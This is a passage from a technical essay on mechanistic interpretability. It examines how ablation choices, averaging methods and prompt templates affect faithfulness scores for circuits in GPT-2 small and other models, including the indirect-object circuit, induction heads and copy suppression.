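*Attention SAEs Scale to GPT-2 Small* reported autoencoders that often recovered more than 80% of the loss with fewer than 20 features active on average. That percentage depends heavily on how much ablating the layer raises the loss, so it doesn't show that the autoencoders captured four-fifths of what the layer does.

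Take a model with a loss of 3.0, and an explanation that raises it to 3.3. Here is how the same explanation scores against three kinds of ablation:

| Loss after ablation | Gap to the full model | Share recovered |
|---|---|---|
| 13.0 | 10.0 | 97% |
| 5.0 | 2.0 | 85% |
| 4.0 | 1.0 | 70% |

Replacing a layer's output with zeros can severely degrade a model's performance, because later layers never received such inputs in training. An explanation compared against that baseline then scores well merely for keeping the activations in their normal range. Replacing the output with its average usually does less damage, which makes it a harder baseline to beat.

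The loss is also a poor measure of how much capability is missing. Language models learn grammar and common phrases early in training, and later improvements in loss are small but take much more computing power. When Gao and colleagues put the reconstructions from a dictionary of 16 million features into GPT-4, its loss rose to that of a model trained with about a tenth of the computing power. A reconstruction could score 97% or 98% and still leave a gap that large, and the missing capabilities may include most of what makes a large model interesting.

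Averaging the loss over tokens can also hide an explanation's errors. Suppose the full model has a loss of 1 on one token and 3 on another, and the explanation has 3 on the first and 1 on the second. Both average 2, so the explanation recovers 100% of the loss despite being wrong about each token. The score can exceed 100% if an explanation leaves out a component that was making the predictions worse. *Causal scrubbing results on induction heads*, which uses the measure throughout, warns that it is not really a fraction because it can be negative or exceed 100%.

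### How much of an attention head do the explanations cover?

Circuits also leave some computation undescribed, because researchers must decide which components to omit. Suppose that ten components each contribute 5% of a behaviour and 100 others each contribute 0.5%. A researcher who ignores every component below 1% will find a neat circuit of ten components that accounts for only half of the behaviour. The indirect-object circuit omits some heads that make small contributions like these. The best tests of the effect of such omissions measure a single mechanism on ordinary text.

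Induction heads have been tested with causal scrubbing, the strictest of these tests. Redwood Research's *Causal Scrubbing* treats an explanation as a claim about which activations do not matter. If the explanation is right, replacing all of those activations with ones from an unrelated text should not affect the behaviour. The method therefore penalises an explanation for leaving out anything important as well as for getting anything wrong.

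The researchers applied the method to a model with two attention layers of eight heads each and no MLPs. They tested it on web text, but only at positions where the current token was on a list of tokens for which induction tends to be useful. The model's loss at these positions was 0.160, and it rose to 0.213 when they gave the induction heads an unrelated text instead. They wanted to know how much of this 0.053 difference the standard account of induction could recover.

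According to that account, the heads use only the current token to decide what to search for, only the previous-token head to find a match, and only the matched token to decide what to copy. The researchers tested these claims one at a time and recovered 51%, 79% and 90% of the difference. When they tested all three together, they recovered 35%, which corresponds to a loss of about 0.194. They then added the information that the account had left out.

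| What the induction heads may use | Difference recovered |
|---|---|
| The standard account | 35% |
| Also the average effect of first-layer heads attending to the current and previous tokens | 62% |
| Also the last three tokens when deciding where to attend | 76% |
| Also the full output of four first-layer heads | 91% |
| The last three tokens, with three first-layer heads treated as if they attended only to the current token | 86% |

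The standard account describes a route that exists, but the heads in this small model also use several others. For example, they seem to respond more strongly when two or more tokens in a row match. Most of the missing 65% turned out to have a fairly compact description, which is encouraging. But the explanation reached 91% partly because the researchers stopped testing what the four heads do and let them run as usual. They preferred the last version in the table, which recovers less but explains more of the mechanism. Any such percentage needs a statement of how specific the explanation was.

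If induction heads are this complicated in a model with 16 heads, the account of them in larger models is probably less complete than the usual diagrams suggest. The test does not show how much less complete. The researchers expected their result to hold for other choices of tokens but did not claim that it covers all text.

*Copy Suppression* (McDougall, Conmy and colleagues, 2023) probably gives the most complete account of a component in a trained language model. It studies head 7 in layer 10 of GPT-2 small, one of the two negative name movers that puzzled Wang and colleagues by lowering the score of the right answer in IOI sentences. The paper finds that, across ordinary web text, the head's main job is to lower the score of a word that earlier layers predict and that has already appeared. Given "All's fair in love and", earlier layers predict "love" again because it has already appeared.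 The head attends back to "love" and lowers its score, which leaves more probability for "war". In IOI sentences, the name movers predict "Mary", which has already appeared, so the head lowers the score of "Mary" too.

The evidence comes from both the head's weights and its behaviour. For 85% of the tokens in GPT-2's vocabulary, attending to a token puts that token among the ten that the head suppresses most. For 96%, the head attends most strongly to a token when the model is already predicting it. To measure how much of the head's direct effect copy suppression explains, McDougall and colleagues removed everything else from the head's output. They compared the model's resulting predicted probabilities, token by token, with the originals and with those after ablating the head's direct effect entirely. Copy suppression accounted for 76.9% of that effect. Because they compared whole sets of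 probabilities and not just the average loss, errors in opposite directions could not cancel out.

The explanation works best where the head matters most, covering 88% of the effect in the 1% of cases where ablating the head changed the predictions most. It doesn't explain when or how strongly the head activates in different contexts, and it covers only the head's direct effect on the output, which is most but not all of what the head does. Still, it applies to far more kinds of text than the IOI study did, and it began with a head that seemed to be an unexplained part of a circuit other researchers had described.

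This is one head out of 144, and it may be unusual in having one main function. Researchers have since surveyed all the heads in GPT-2 small by training sparse autoencoders on the attention layers and reading the ten features most closely tied to each head. All ten features were related for 14 heads, or just under 10%, and all but one or two were related for another eight. They concluded that more than 90% of the heads do at least two different things, and used ablation to confirm this for one head, which both copies numbers and completes web addresses.

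The survey is a rough guide. A person spent a short time on each head, and ten features may miss a rarer role, so some of the 14 heads may have more than one. The standard for calling features "related" was also high. One head's features all tracked the general subject of the text, which might be considered a single role, but it was counted as having several because the subjects differed. Even a generous count would leave most heads without a one-line description. Some heads in the IOI circuit had no top features that reflected their IOI role, possibly because it is not their main one.

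Heads in a larger and more recent model look similar. In *HeadVis*, Luger, Kamath and colleagues (2026) examined a few heads in Claude 3.5 Haiku over a broad range of text and concluded that a head's behaviour there rarely matches what a narrow task suggests. One head, which an earlier study had found helps the model track line width, also connects the two halves of long words that the model has split into tokens, and the two halves of years such as 1776. Even this head, their cleanest case, had a limit that neither its attention patterns nor the features involved had revealed: it attends strongly only for years from 1000 to 1986.

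Luger and colleagues said they only partly understood another head. They generated 185 sentences that listed five cities as belonging to one country, with one city that did not. In 98% of them, the head attended from the country's name more to the odd city than to any of the others. But on ordinary text, many of the head's strongest examples did not clearly fit this pattern, and some had nothing to do with places. Testing only the generated sentences, as studies built on templates often do, would have made the head seem better understood than it was.

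### Is the undescribed part diffuse?

Some of the remainder has turned out to be describable, rather than a mass of tiny interactions. In the following cases, the gap reflected the limits of researchers' current description more than the nature of the network. The negative name movers had a simple job that became visible on a wider range of text. Longer matches and a few extra heads accounted for much of what the standard account of induction missed. The predictable part of the autoencoder error behaves as expected if it consists of features that a larger dictionary would find.

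There is also reason to think that sparse autoencoders would miss any diffuse computation. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?* (2026) analyses a simplified model of a behaviour, such as reasoning, that usually comes with a recognisable cue, such as certain words. Suppose that the cue has a strength of 1 along one direction, and that the behaviour's own variation is just as large in total but spread over 100 directions with a strength of 0.1 each. A common penalty for keeping features sparse subtracts a fixed amount from every feature and sets anything smaller to zero. If that amount is 0.2, the autoencoder keeps 0.8 of the cue and none of the variation, even if its dictionary contains exactly the right directions. The analysis is idealised and does not measure how common such behaviours are, but it shows that an autoencoder can capture a cue while discarding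 the process that accompanies it.

The error that stays constant as dictionaries grow might contain discarded material of this kind. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* lists other possible explanations, including a dense component alongside the sparse features, features that lie along curves instead of straight lines, and training failures. Researchers do not know how much each contributes. There is even less evidence for diffuse computation in attention layers. Luger and colleagues suspected that some behaviours are spread over several heads and cannot be read from any one of them, but knew of no confirmed example in a real language model.

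One of their heads fits neither picture. It had seemed to pick the answers to multiple-choice questions, but on ordinary text it also helps with dialogue, classifying reviews and other tasks in which the model is about to repeat something relevant. The researchers' best guess is that it has a single role, which they could describe only loosely as copying whatever the model has marked as relevant. The features involved differ completely between tasks, and no small set of directions captures them all. Although all of this happens in one head, the researchers could not describe it precisely enough to test their description. Some of the undescribed computation in networks may also be easy to locate, and perhaps even unified, but lack the kind of short explanation found for the famous circuits.

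## Does the indirect-object circuit hold up when the test changes?

The IOI circuit includes only 26 of GPT-2 small's 144 attention heads, so the claim that it explains the behaviour depends on how well those heads perform the task without the others. Wang and colleagues reported that the circuit achieves 87% of the full model's performance. Other researchers have since tested the same circuit in slightly different ways and obtained both lower and far higher scores.

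### How Wang and colleagues arrived at 87%

The figure is a measure of faithfulness, which for this task is the percentage of the model's logit difference that the circuit recovers:

faithfulness = (average logit difference of the circuit / average logit difference of the full model) × 100%.

The full model's average logit difference was 3.56. To measure the circuit on its own, the researchers ran the model on IOI sentences and mean-ablated every head outside the circuit, taking the means from their sentences with three unrelated names. They also mean-ablated the circuit's own heads at token positions where those heads have no role in the circuit. The logit difference fell by 0.46 to 3.10, or 87% of the full model's.

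At a score of 100%, the circuit favours the right name as strongly as the model does on average. At 0% it has no preference, and below 0% it prefers the wrong name. Above 100% it favours the right name more strongly than the model does, so 120% is as inaccurate as 80%.

Wang and colleagues did not think a high faithfulness score was enough. They also built a naive circuit with half as many heads as their 26-head circuit, leaving out the backup and negative name movers. The naive circuit's average logit difference was within 0.1 of the full model's, closer than the 26-head circuit's, so selecting for faithfulness alone would have favored the less complete explanation.

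The researchers therefore also tested completeness by ablating the same heads in both the circuit and the full model. If the circuit contains everything that matters, the two should get worse together. This happened when the researchers ablated random sets of heads or a whole class at once. But when they searched for the most damaging sets by adding one head at a time, they found some that left the logit differences of the circuit and the model up to 3.09 apart, almost as much as the model's original logit difference. These sets mixed heads from several classes, and the researchers could not interpret them. The naive circuit did about as badly in the same search.

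### The choices behind a faithfulness score

In *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024) identified six choices that researchers make in this kind of test. They compared seven earlier studies, including the IOI paper, and no two made the same six choices.

| Choice | Options | Original IOI test |
|---|---|---|
| Size of the parts | Heads and MLPs, single neurons, or sparse features | Heads |
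| What to ablate | Nodes, edges, or whole paths from input to output | Nodes |
| Replacement value | Zero, noise, an average, or the value on another input | Average |
| Token positions | All, or specific ones | Specific |
| Direction | Ablate parts of a normal run, or restore parts of an altered one | Ablate |
| Set | The circuit, or everything outside it | Everything outside |

A node is a component such as an attention head, and an edge is a connection that carries one component's output to another. Ablating a head changes what every later component receives from it, whereas ablating an edge changes this for only one later component. Wang and colleagues described their circuit as a set of edges, such as those from the S-inhibition heads to the queries of the name movers, but they tested it by ablating nodes. Their test therefore let the 26 heads influence one another through any connection,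 including those outside the circuit.

Combining direction and set gives four possible tests. A researcher can run the model on an ordinary IOI sentence and ablate either the circuit, which should destroy the behaviour, or everything else, which should leave it intact. The researcher can also run the model on an altered sentence and insert activations from the ordinary one. Inserting them into the circuit should bring the behaviour back, and inserting them everywhere else should not. Bringing the behaviour back is a less strict test of the circuit than keeping it intact, because the restored heads can pass correct information along connections outside the circuit.

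### The same circuit under other tests

Miller and colleagues first repeated the IOI test using edges instead of nodes, and the scores rose substantially. When they also kept to the token positions that Wang and colleagues had specified, the median score was well above 100%. They found this concerning because this version of the test is closest to the IOI paper's claims. If the right name scores further above the wrong one without the other connections, those connections must on balance narrow the gap, and a full account of the behaviour would have to include them.

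Scores were also lower when Miller and colleagues replaced activations with values from individual sentences containing three unrelated names, instead of an average over many such sentences. The drop was statistically significant when they ablated nodes but not when they ablated edges. Scores also fell consistently when they ablated at every token position, ignoring the positions that Wang and colleagues had specified.

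A different circuit, for recalling which sport an athlete plays, shows that replacing activations with averages can give different results from replacing them with activations from a single example. The model, Pythia-2.8B, chooses among three sports, so guessing is right 33% of the time. When Miller and colleagues replaced the whole model's activations with averages, its accuracy was about 33%. When they used activations from a prompt about another athlete, both the fully ablated model and the circuit had 0% accuracy. The other athlete always played a different sport, so the replacement removed evidence for the right answer and added evidence for a wrong one. The researchers who proposed this circuit were trying to locate where the model recalls the fact, not to isolate everything it needs, so the result does not refute them.

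The IOI score also depended on details that seem to have little to do with the mechanism, including the order of the names. Researchers label the right answer A and the other name B, so "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave a drink to" is BABA, and the version with "Mary and John" is ABBA. The same rule solves both, but the circuit scored systematically higher on BABA sentences. Its scores also rose steadily with the number of sentences used to compute the average activations. Wang and colleagues had used about seven for each template.

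Miller and colleagues argue that other testing choices would have given the IOI researchers much less confidence in their circuit and might have led them to include different edges. This matters more than whether the best single figure is 87%, because researchers use these scores to decide when a circuit is finished, and the choice of test can therefore affect what the circuit contains.

### Averages and single prompts

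Even with the ablation fixed, researchers have to decide how to combine the results from different prompts. Wang and colleagues averaged the logit differences first and then calculated a percentage. When Miller and colleagues calculated a percentage for each prompt and then averaged those, the result was substantially higher. An invented example with three prompts shows how far apart the two methods can be:

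| Prompt | Full model's logit difference | Circuit's logit difference | Circuit as a share of the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 3 | 75% |
| 2 | 4 | 3 | 75% |
| 3 | 0.5 | 2 | 400% |

The ratio of the means is 8/8.5, or 94%, while the mean of the ratios is 183%. Neither figure matches the result on any of the three prompts. The 94% looks good only because the circuit is too weak on two prompts and too strong on the third, and these errors largely cancel in the average. The 183% comes mostly from a prompt on which the model had almost no preference between the two names.

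Miller and colleagues found that scores varied widely across individual IOI prompts. The middle half of the scores spanned as much as 50 percentage points, and a few prompts scored tens of thousands of percent. These extreme scores exaggerate the mismatch between the circuit and the model. If the model is almost undecided between the names, with a logit difference of 0.01, a circuit with a logit difference of 2 scores 20,000%, even though the two logit differences are less than 2 apart.

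The spread in the middle half is harder to dismiss because it excludes the extremes. For many sentences, heads or connections outside the circuit must be making the model's preference noticeably stronger or weaker, and these effects partly cancel in the average. So the circuit is a better account of how GPT-2 small does the task on average than of how it completes any particular sentence. Miller and colleagues recommend reporting the worst cases as well as the average.

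### A model whose algorithm is known

Nobody knows the true circuit in GPT-2 small, so it is hard to say which of these tests is right. Miller and colleagues therefore used Tracr, a tool that converts a short program into the weights of a tiny transformer, with no training. One such model, X-Proportion, reads a string of letters and outputs, at each position, the proportion of letters so far that are "x". For the string y, x, z, x, w, the correct outputs are 0, 1/2, 1/3, 1/2 and 2/5.

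X-Proportion has an edge that runs directly from the input to its one working attention head. The head uses this edge only for each letter's position in the string.

Suppose a researcher tests the edge by resample ablation, replacing its activation with the one from another string. The third letter is in the same position in every string, so the head receives the same positional information, the output does not change, and the edge seems unnecessary. If the researcher sets the activation to zero instead, the positional information is lost and the edge turns out to be essential. The two experiments give different circuits, even though both are sound and the researcher knows exactly what program the model runs.

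The difference between ablation methods had already caused confusion. An earlier study compared three automatic methods for finding circuits. All three used or approximated resample ablation, but the study scored them against the circuit that zero ablation requires, and all three seemed to make mistakes. Miller and colleagues adapted the methods so that they all searched over edges, then scored them against the circuit that resample ablation requires. Each method recovered that circuit perfectly.

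Miller and colleagues concluded that the task "cannot be separated from the ablation methodology". For X-Proportion, a researcher has to decide whether working out a letter's position is part of the task. For IOI, they have to decide whether the circuit should explain why the model outputs a name at all. Miller and colleagues suggest zero ablation if it should, and mean ablation if it should explain only which name the model picks. There is no single correct circuit until someone specifies the ablation, so more precise measurement would not settle which circuit is correct.

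### Statistical tests of six circuits

A percentage is also hard to judge without knowing what a perfect circuit or a random one would score. *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs* (Shi, Beltran-Velez and colleagues, 2024) presents statistical tests for three properties of an ideal circuit.

- **Preserved behaviour.** The circuit should do as well as the full model, so each should outscore the other on about half of the inputs. The researchers allowed anything between 40% and 60%.
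- **Localisation.** Ablating the circuit should remove everything relevant to the task. The scores of what remains should then be statistically unrelated to the full model's scores on the same inputs.
- **Minimality.** Every edge should matter. The researchers added random paths to the circuit, ablated edges from those paths, and measured how much the score changed. A real edge passes if ablating it has a larger effect than ablating at least 90% of the random ones.

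They applied the tests to two Tracr models and four circuits from the research literature. The four were the IOI circuit, an induction circuit, one that predicts a later year in sentences such as "The war lasted from the year 1973 to the year 19", and one that predicts the next variable name in a Python function's documentation.

| Circuit | Model | Preserved behaviour | Localisation | Minimality |
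|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two compiled circuits | Tracr | Pass | Pass | Pass |
| Induction | Two-layer toy transformer | Fail | Pass | Pass |
| IOI | GPT-2 small | Fail | Fail | Fail |
| Later year | GPT-2 small | Fail | Fail | Fail |
| Python documentation | Four-layer toy transformer | Fail | Fail | Pass in the main text, fail in the appendix |

The IOI circuit failed all three tests, but the tests are strict. The test for preserved behaviour counts how often the circuit outscores the model, not by how much, so a circuit that reached 99% of the model's score on every input would fail. IOI came closest of the four circuits to passing this test. In the appendix, Shi and colleagues report that it outscored the model on 24% of inputs, compared with 10% for the Python circuit, 7% for the later-years circuit and 3% for the induction circuit.

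The 24% also illustrates Miller and colleagues' point. In their edge test, the median score was above 100%, so the circuit outscored the model on more than half of the prompts. Shi and colleagues also ablated edges, but they used activations from altered sentences and followed the set-up of a study that ablated at all token positions. Both changes tended to lower the score in Miller and colleagues' experiments. The same published circuit therefore usually scores higher than the model in one test and lower in the other.

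When Shi and colleagues tested minimality, they could remove about 20% of the IOI circuit's edges and about half of the later-year circuit's edges with little effect on faithfulness. Wang and colleagues had found that each head in their IOI circuit contributed at least 1% of the original logit difference, but they measured this after ablating other heads that might hide its contribution. The two results are compatible, because every head can contribute even if some connections between heads are unnecessary.

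The IOI circuit did better when compared with random circuits. It was significantly more faithful than random circuits containing 90% of the model's edges, and ablating it did more damage than ablating a random set of edges of the same size. Ablating it even did more damage than ablating the entire model when the replacement activations came from altered sentences, but not when they were zeros. Shi and colleagues concluded that the damage from removing a circuit is not enough to judge it by, and that the published circuits fall short of the ideal but are far from random.

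Of the four circuits from the research literature, the induction circuit came closest to the ideal, but comparing it with the IOI circuit is not entirely fair. An automatic method had found the induction circuit by zero ablation in a toy transformer with 16 heads, and Shi and colleagues also tested it by zero ablation. They tested the IOI circuit, which comes from a much larger model, with a different ablation from the one Wang and colleagues had used to validate it. Passing the localisation test is also only moderate evidence of localisation, because a circuit passes when the test detects no relationship, and Shi's team did not measure how often the test misses one.

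### Better tests and narrower claims

Before these results, *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* (Zhang and Nanda, 2023) looked for the IOI heads again using activation patching, which replaces an activation with its value on another input. Zhang and Nanda altered the second "John" in each sentence, either by swapping it for "Mary" or by adding random noise to it, and then restored one head at a time. The two methods picked out different heads, and neither found more than one of the three name movers. When they altered the first "John" and "Mary" instead, almost every version of the experiment found all three.

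Zhang and Nanda recommend swapping names rather than adding noise, because noise gives the model inputs unlike those in its training data. On ordinary sentences, the name movers gave an average of 58% of their attention to the right name. With noise, they divided their attention almost evenly, 26% to one name and 21% to the other, so the noise had disrupted the mechanism as well as removing the information. Zhang and Nanda also prefer to measure the logit difference rather than the probability of the right name. Swapping the names had already reduced that probability to about 3%, so it could hardly fall further, and the experiment can miss the negative name movers, which are heads that lower it.

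Their results are partly reassuring for the IOI circuit. In the experiments that altered the second "John", every head they detected was already in the circuit. Changing the method affected how much of the circuit they recovered but did not produce a competing set of heads.

*How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) uses an imaginary circuit to show why the direction of patching matters. If a component works only when it receives the right signal from both A and B, corrupting either one breaks the behaviour, but restoring only one does not bring it back. If the component needs only A or B, restoring either is enough, but corrupting only one has no effect because the other still works. Patching in one direction can therefore miss components that patching in the other would find. Chains of heads resemble the first case, and the IOI circuit's backup heads resemble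 the second.

Heimersheim and Nanda advise researchers to choose altered sentences according to what they want to trace. Replacing "Mary" with "Alice" shows where the model represents the names themselves. Changing which name is repeated also shows where it represents their positions. Small changes like these are useful for exploring, but a test of a finished circuit should change everything the circuit is supposed to track. Even then, the result applies only to the kinds of prompt tested.

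More recent studies often check whether a result survives a different ablation, and some results do. *Function Induction and Task Generalization* (2025) examined how a model continues a pattern of sums whose answers are all one too high. When the researchers ablated the heads they thought responsible, the model went back to ordinary addition, whether they used zeros, averages or values specific to each example. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (2026) tried four replacement values when looking for the IOI backup heads. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, its method scored between 0.94 and 0.97, while ablating one head at a time scored between 0.60 and 0.75.

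Other circuits score very differently when the ablation method changes. *Circuit Condensation* (2026) trained models further so that fewer edges would be needed for a given behaviour, and tested the resulting circuits with activations from altered prompts. When mean ablation was used instead, the accuracy of two circuits for Python documentation fell to zero, while one in another model stayed at 92%. For IOI, mean ablation had been the more lenient test. No standard correction can therefore convert a score under one ablation into a score under another.

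Baselines have become more common as well. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026) measures the score of a model with everything ablated, subtracts it from both the circuit's score and the full model's, and then divides the circuit's result by the full model's. This matters most when guessing scores fairly well, as with the three sports. If guessing scores 33%, the full model 93% and the circuit 63%, simple division gives 68%, but the circuit has recovered only half of the full model's improvement over guessing. Comparing a circuit with random ones is a less demanding test. In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026), all 75 circuits outperformed all 100 random sets of edges of the same size.

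Defenders of circuit research can reply that none of this makes a precise claim false. Under mean ablation of nodes, with the templates and token positions that Wang and colleagues specified, the IOI circuit recovers 87% of the average logit difference. Much of what they learned about individual heads, such as that name movers copy names, does not depend on that figure. Miller and colleagues also ask for precise claims, recommending that researchers describe their procedure exactly and decide what task they expect the circuit to perform.

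This defence is fair, but it supports a narrower claim than the one that made the circuit famous. The tests support the conclusion that these heads account for much of the model's choice between two names when the other heads are set to their average for sentences of the same form, but not the stronger conclusion that the 26 heads and their listed connections are the whole mechanism. *Causal Localization of Evidence Effects in Transformers* (2026) separates three such claims in its own results and treats each as needing its own evidence. The claims are that a small set of heads affects the output, that a statistical hypothesis is rejected, and that the same heads are reused in other settings.

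The narrower claim also makes it harder to judge whether the IOI circuit is typical. Comparing its 87% with the scores of circuits for other behaviours would not reliably show whether it is unusually clean. The seven studies that Miller and colleagues compared used seven different procedures, and changing the procedure can change a circuit's score by more than the differences one would be looking for. A useful comparison would have to apply the same test to many circuits, and preferably several tests, since a circuit may do best on the test its discoverers used to find it.

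## Does the indirect-object circuit hold up on other prompts?

The tests in the last section changed how researchers measured the IOI circuit but used the same kind of sentence as Wang and colleagues. Those sentences come from 15 templates, each of which can take the two names in either order. *All Circuits Lead to Rome* (2026) reprints templates from the set, along with the eight objects that one person can give the other: a ring, a kiss, a bone, a basketball, a computer, a necklace, a drink and a snack. The two people are working together in one template, commuting in another and finding the object somewhere in a third, but in every template the right answer is the name that has appeared only once.

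A model that discards repeated names and a model that tracks who is giving and who is receiving would complete all of these sentences the same way. Researchers need prompts that the two models would complete differently to tell them apart.

### Repeating the other name

Nainani, Vaidyanathan and colleagues (2024), in *Adaptive Circuit Behavior and Generalization in Mechanistic Interpretability*, wrote prompts that add a short clause, "Mary was happy", before John gives away the drink. Both names then appear twice, so a rule that discards repeated names leaves none to output. In a second version they also added "Mary sat on a bench", so "Mary" appears three times and "John" twice. If the model suppresses whichever name appears most often, it should answer "John".

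Wang and colleagues tested the full model on similar sentences and found that it did worse, but they did not run the circuit on them. Nainani and colleagues ran both the full model and the circuit on 200 prompts of each type.

| Times "Mary" appears | Full model's logit difference | Circuit's logit difference | Circuit as a share of the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Once (original task) | 3.48 | 3.12 | 90% |
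| Twice | 2.12 | 2.72 | 129% |
| Three times | 1.23 | 3.17 | 259% |

The model still favours "Mary" on the altered prompts, but less and less strongly. When "Mary" appears twice, the logit difference is 2.12, which means the model assigns "Mary" about eight times the probability of "John". The circuit hardly weakens, and it does better than the model on the prompts that its published algorithm should be unable to solve.

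Nainani and colleagues traced this result to the way researchers test circuits. They called the effect, which occurs when "Mary" appears twice, S2 hacking. S2 is the usual label for the second mention of the subject, John.

1. Wang and colleagues' circuit includes the duplicate-token and induction heads only at the second "John", because in the original sentences no other name is a repeat. To test the circuit, researchers mean-ablate those heads everywhere else.
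2. In the full model, the same heads also act at the second "Mary" and mark her name as a repeat. In the circuit, the ablation has erased that mark, so only "John" carries one.
3. The S-inhibition heads at the final "to" look for the repeated name. One of them, head 8.6 (head 6 of layer 8, counting from zero), attends about equally to the second "John" and the second "Mary" in the full model. In the circuit, it attends to "John" more than twice as much.
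4. The name movers therefore turn away from "John" and copy "Mary".

The circuit gets the answer right because its definition already specifies which name is wrong. The full model isn't given this information, and the repeated "Mary" disrupts some of its heads. Two other S-inhibition heads attend mostly to "John" even in the full model, which may be why the model still tends to answer correctly.

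Nainani and colleagues used Wang and colleagues' method to search for the circuits that handle these prompts. The same 26 heads mattered most. The main difference was that the duplicate-token and previous-token heads also needed input from the extra mentions of "Mary". Nainani and colleagues counted 110 edges in the original circuit and added 10 for the second "Mary" and another 10 for the third, so the original edges make up 92% of one new circuit and 85% of the other. They concluded that the circuit "generalizes surprisingly well", since the model reuses all of its parts and adds only a few inputs.

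This is good evidence that the heads keep their roles even when the sentence contains two repeated names. The overlap percentages are weaker evidence than they look, because the researchers built the new circuits by restoring connections to the old one. The new circuits also recover only 77% and 78% of the model's logit difference, compared with 90% for the original circuit on the original task.

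The three-step rule generalizes less well than the heads do. When both names are repeated, the rule doesn't specify which one to suppress. Nainani and colleagues found that the choice depends partly on the order of the names. The model and the new circuit both did better when "Mary" came before "John", and one previous-token head attended mainly to whichever name came first. The researchers left the rest of the mechanism to later work.

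### Reused heads and different signals

The order of the names also affects the original task. Franco, Rohr and colleagues (2026), in *Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models*, traced a separate circuit for every IOI prompt instead of averaging over many. Their method needs no ablated runs or altered sentences. It works from the score that a head computes before deciding how much attention to pay to a position:

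score = Σ σ (x · u)(v · y)

Here *x* is the residual stream at the position where the head acts, and *y* is the residual stream at the position it might attend to. The head's weights determine the paired directions *u* and *v* and the strength σ of each pair. The score is high when *x* contains a lot of some *u* and *y* contains a lot of the matching *v*. Each term splits further into contributions from the earlier components that wrote to the stream. Franco and colleagues call one component's contribution along one direction a signal.

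They then remove signals from the calculation, starting with the most influential, until the head's attention to that position falls below a threshold. They add the removed signals to the circuit and repeat the procedure for the components that produced those signals, working back towards the input.

GPT-2 small's circuits, grouped by how many signals they shared, fell into two groups that matched the order of the names. One group contained the ABBA sentences, where the right answer comes first, and the other contained the BABA sentences. Within each group, it made no clear difference which of the 15 templates a prompt used. Wording mattered more in Pythia-160M, a language model of similar size, where the circuits formed a larger number of small groups that followed the templates.

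Much of GPT-2 small's circuit was the same for both groups of prompts. The clearest difference was at head 9.9, one of the three name movers, which received very different signals in each group. Franco and colleagues illustrate this with a typical sentence from each group.

- **BABA:** "Then, Jack and Kelly went to the garden. Jack gave a basketball to". Four heads mark "Kelly" with a signal described as "second item in a parallel pair". Head 8.6 writes a matching signal at "to", and head 9.9 attends to "Kelly" because the two match.
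- **ABBA:** "While Justin and Daniel were working at the house, Daniel gave a snack to". "Justin" is the first of the pair, so that signal cannot pick him out. Head 9.9 relies on vaguer cues about parallel or repeated structure.

These findings are compatible with those of Nainani and colleagues, because the two studies counted different things. A 100% overlap in heads means that the same heads matter in both kinds of sentence, whether or not they receive the same information. Head 9.9 copies a name to the output in both sentences above, so a list of heads would show no difference between them. Franco and colleagues counted a match only if the same earlier component had written to the head along the same direction, and by that standard the two sentences differ a good deal. Wang and colleagues had already found that the S-inhibition signal depends more on a name's position than on the name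 itself, so it is not very surprising that swapping the positions changes the signals.

Franco and colleagues found the same thing across languages when they translated the task into Spanish, French and Portuguese and traced circuits in mGPT, a multilingual model. The model used many of the same components in every language. Its circuits grouped first by the order of the names and then by language, and more closely related languages tended to have more similar circuits. Four languages give only six pairs to compare, and the researchers call the link between relatedness and circuit similarity suggestive.

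They are similarly cautious about the descriptions of signals, which a language model wrote and a separate automated check scored. In GPT-2 small, 63% of the signals had a description that fitted the signal's strongest examples better than it fitted random text. This shows that the signals are not noise, but "second item in a parallel pair" may still be a loose paraphrase of what the head detects. The traces also stop at the MLPs, so if an MLP wrote the important signal, the method does not show why.

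### Do different circuits mean different mechanisms?

*Many Circuits, One Mechanism* shows how easily two circuits can look different even when the model is doing the same thing. Its main task was copying rather than IOI. After a sequence such as A B C D, some other tokens, and then A B C again, the model should predict D. The researchers divided tokens into four bands by how common they were in the training data and used an automatic method to find circuits for each band in five Pythia models.

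The circuits differed between frequency bands, and those for rare tokens were larger, but this doesn't show that the models copy rare and common words differently. Connections found only in one band's circuit helped just as much on the other bands. In the four larger models, the connections that most bands shared recovered at least 99% of the circuits' performance. Swapping internal activations between bands made no reliable difference. Repeating the search on the same band also produced a different circuit. The researchers call this "phantom specialization". Several sets of connections work equally well, and small differences in the input affect which set the search returns.

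They also checked that their tests could detect a real difference. They trained small transformers on a task with two rules, copying from the prompt and recalling a memorised answer, and confirmed by ablation that six of these models used different components for the two rules. The tests detected the difference in all six.

This is a reason for caution about Franco and colleagues' two groups, but it does not refute the finding. Franco and colleagues looked at which positions and directions carry information into a head, and the copying study did not test for specialisation at that level. A search that picked arbitrarily among equivalent connections would also be unlikely to produce two groups that match the order of the names so closely.

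A more direct test is to find a circuit on one kind of sentence and see whether it works on another. Rai, Geva and Yao (2026), in *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models*, did this for seven versions of the IOI task, which differed in whether they involved two people or three, in their grammar, and in whether they used names or single letters. In GPT-2 small, they compared seven pairs of versions. In six pairs, only one of the two circuits worked on the other version's sentences, and in the seventh pair neither did.

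A circuit failed this test if its faithfulness fell short by more than sampling noise could explain, so some of the failures may be small. When a pair of circuits worked in only one direction, one mechanism might include the other, or the two might just overlap. By contrast, all nine pairs of copying circuits that Rai and colleagues compared, across three models, worked in both directions. This fits the result from the frequency bands and suggests that copying is unusually uniform and a poor guide to how IOI circuits behave.

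Rai and colleagues also found that a circuit can score high on faithfulness while mixing different mechanisms. In Llama-3.1-8B, a circuit for addition scored −0.17 on recalling which object was in which box, where 1 matches the full model and 0 is no better than ablating everything. A single circuit found on an even mix of the two tasks scored 0.92 on addition and 0.70 on boxes, at least as good as the circuits found for each task alone. Nearly all of its connections came from one or both of those circuits. Wang and colleagues' sentences contain both name orders, so their 26 heads could likewise combine two partly different procedures and still score high.

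### Ordinary sentences on which the circuit fails

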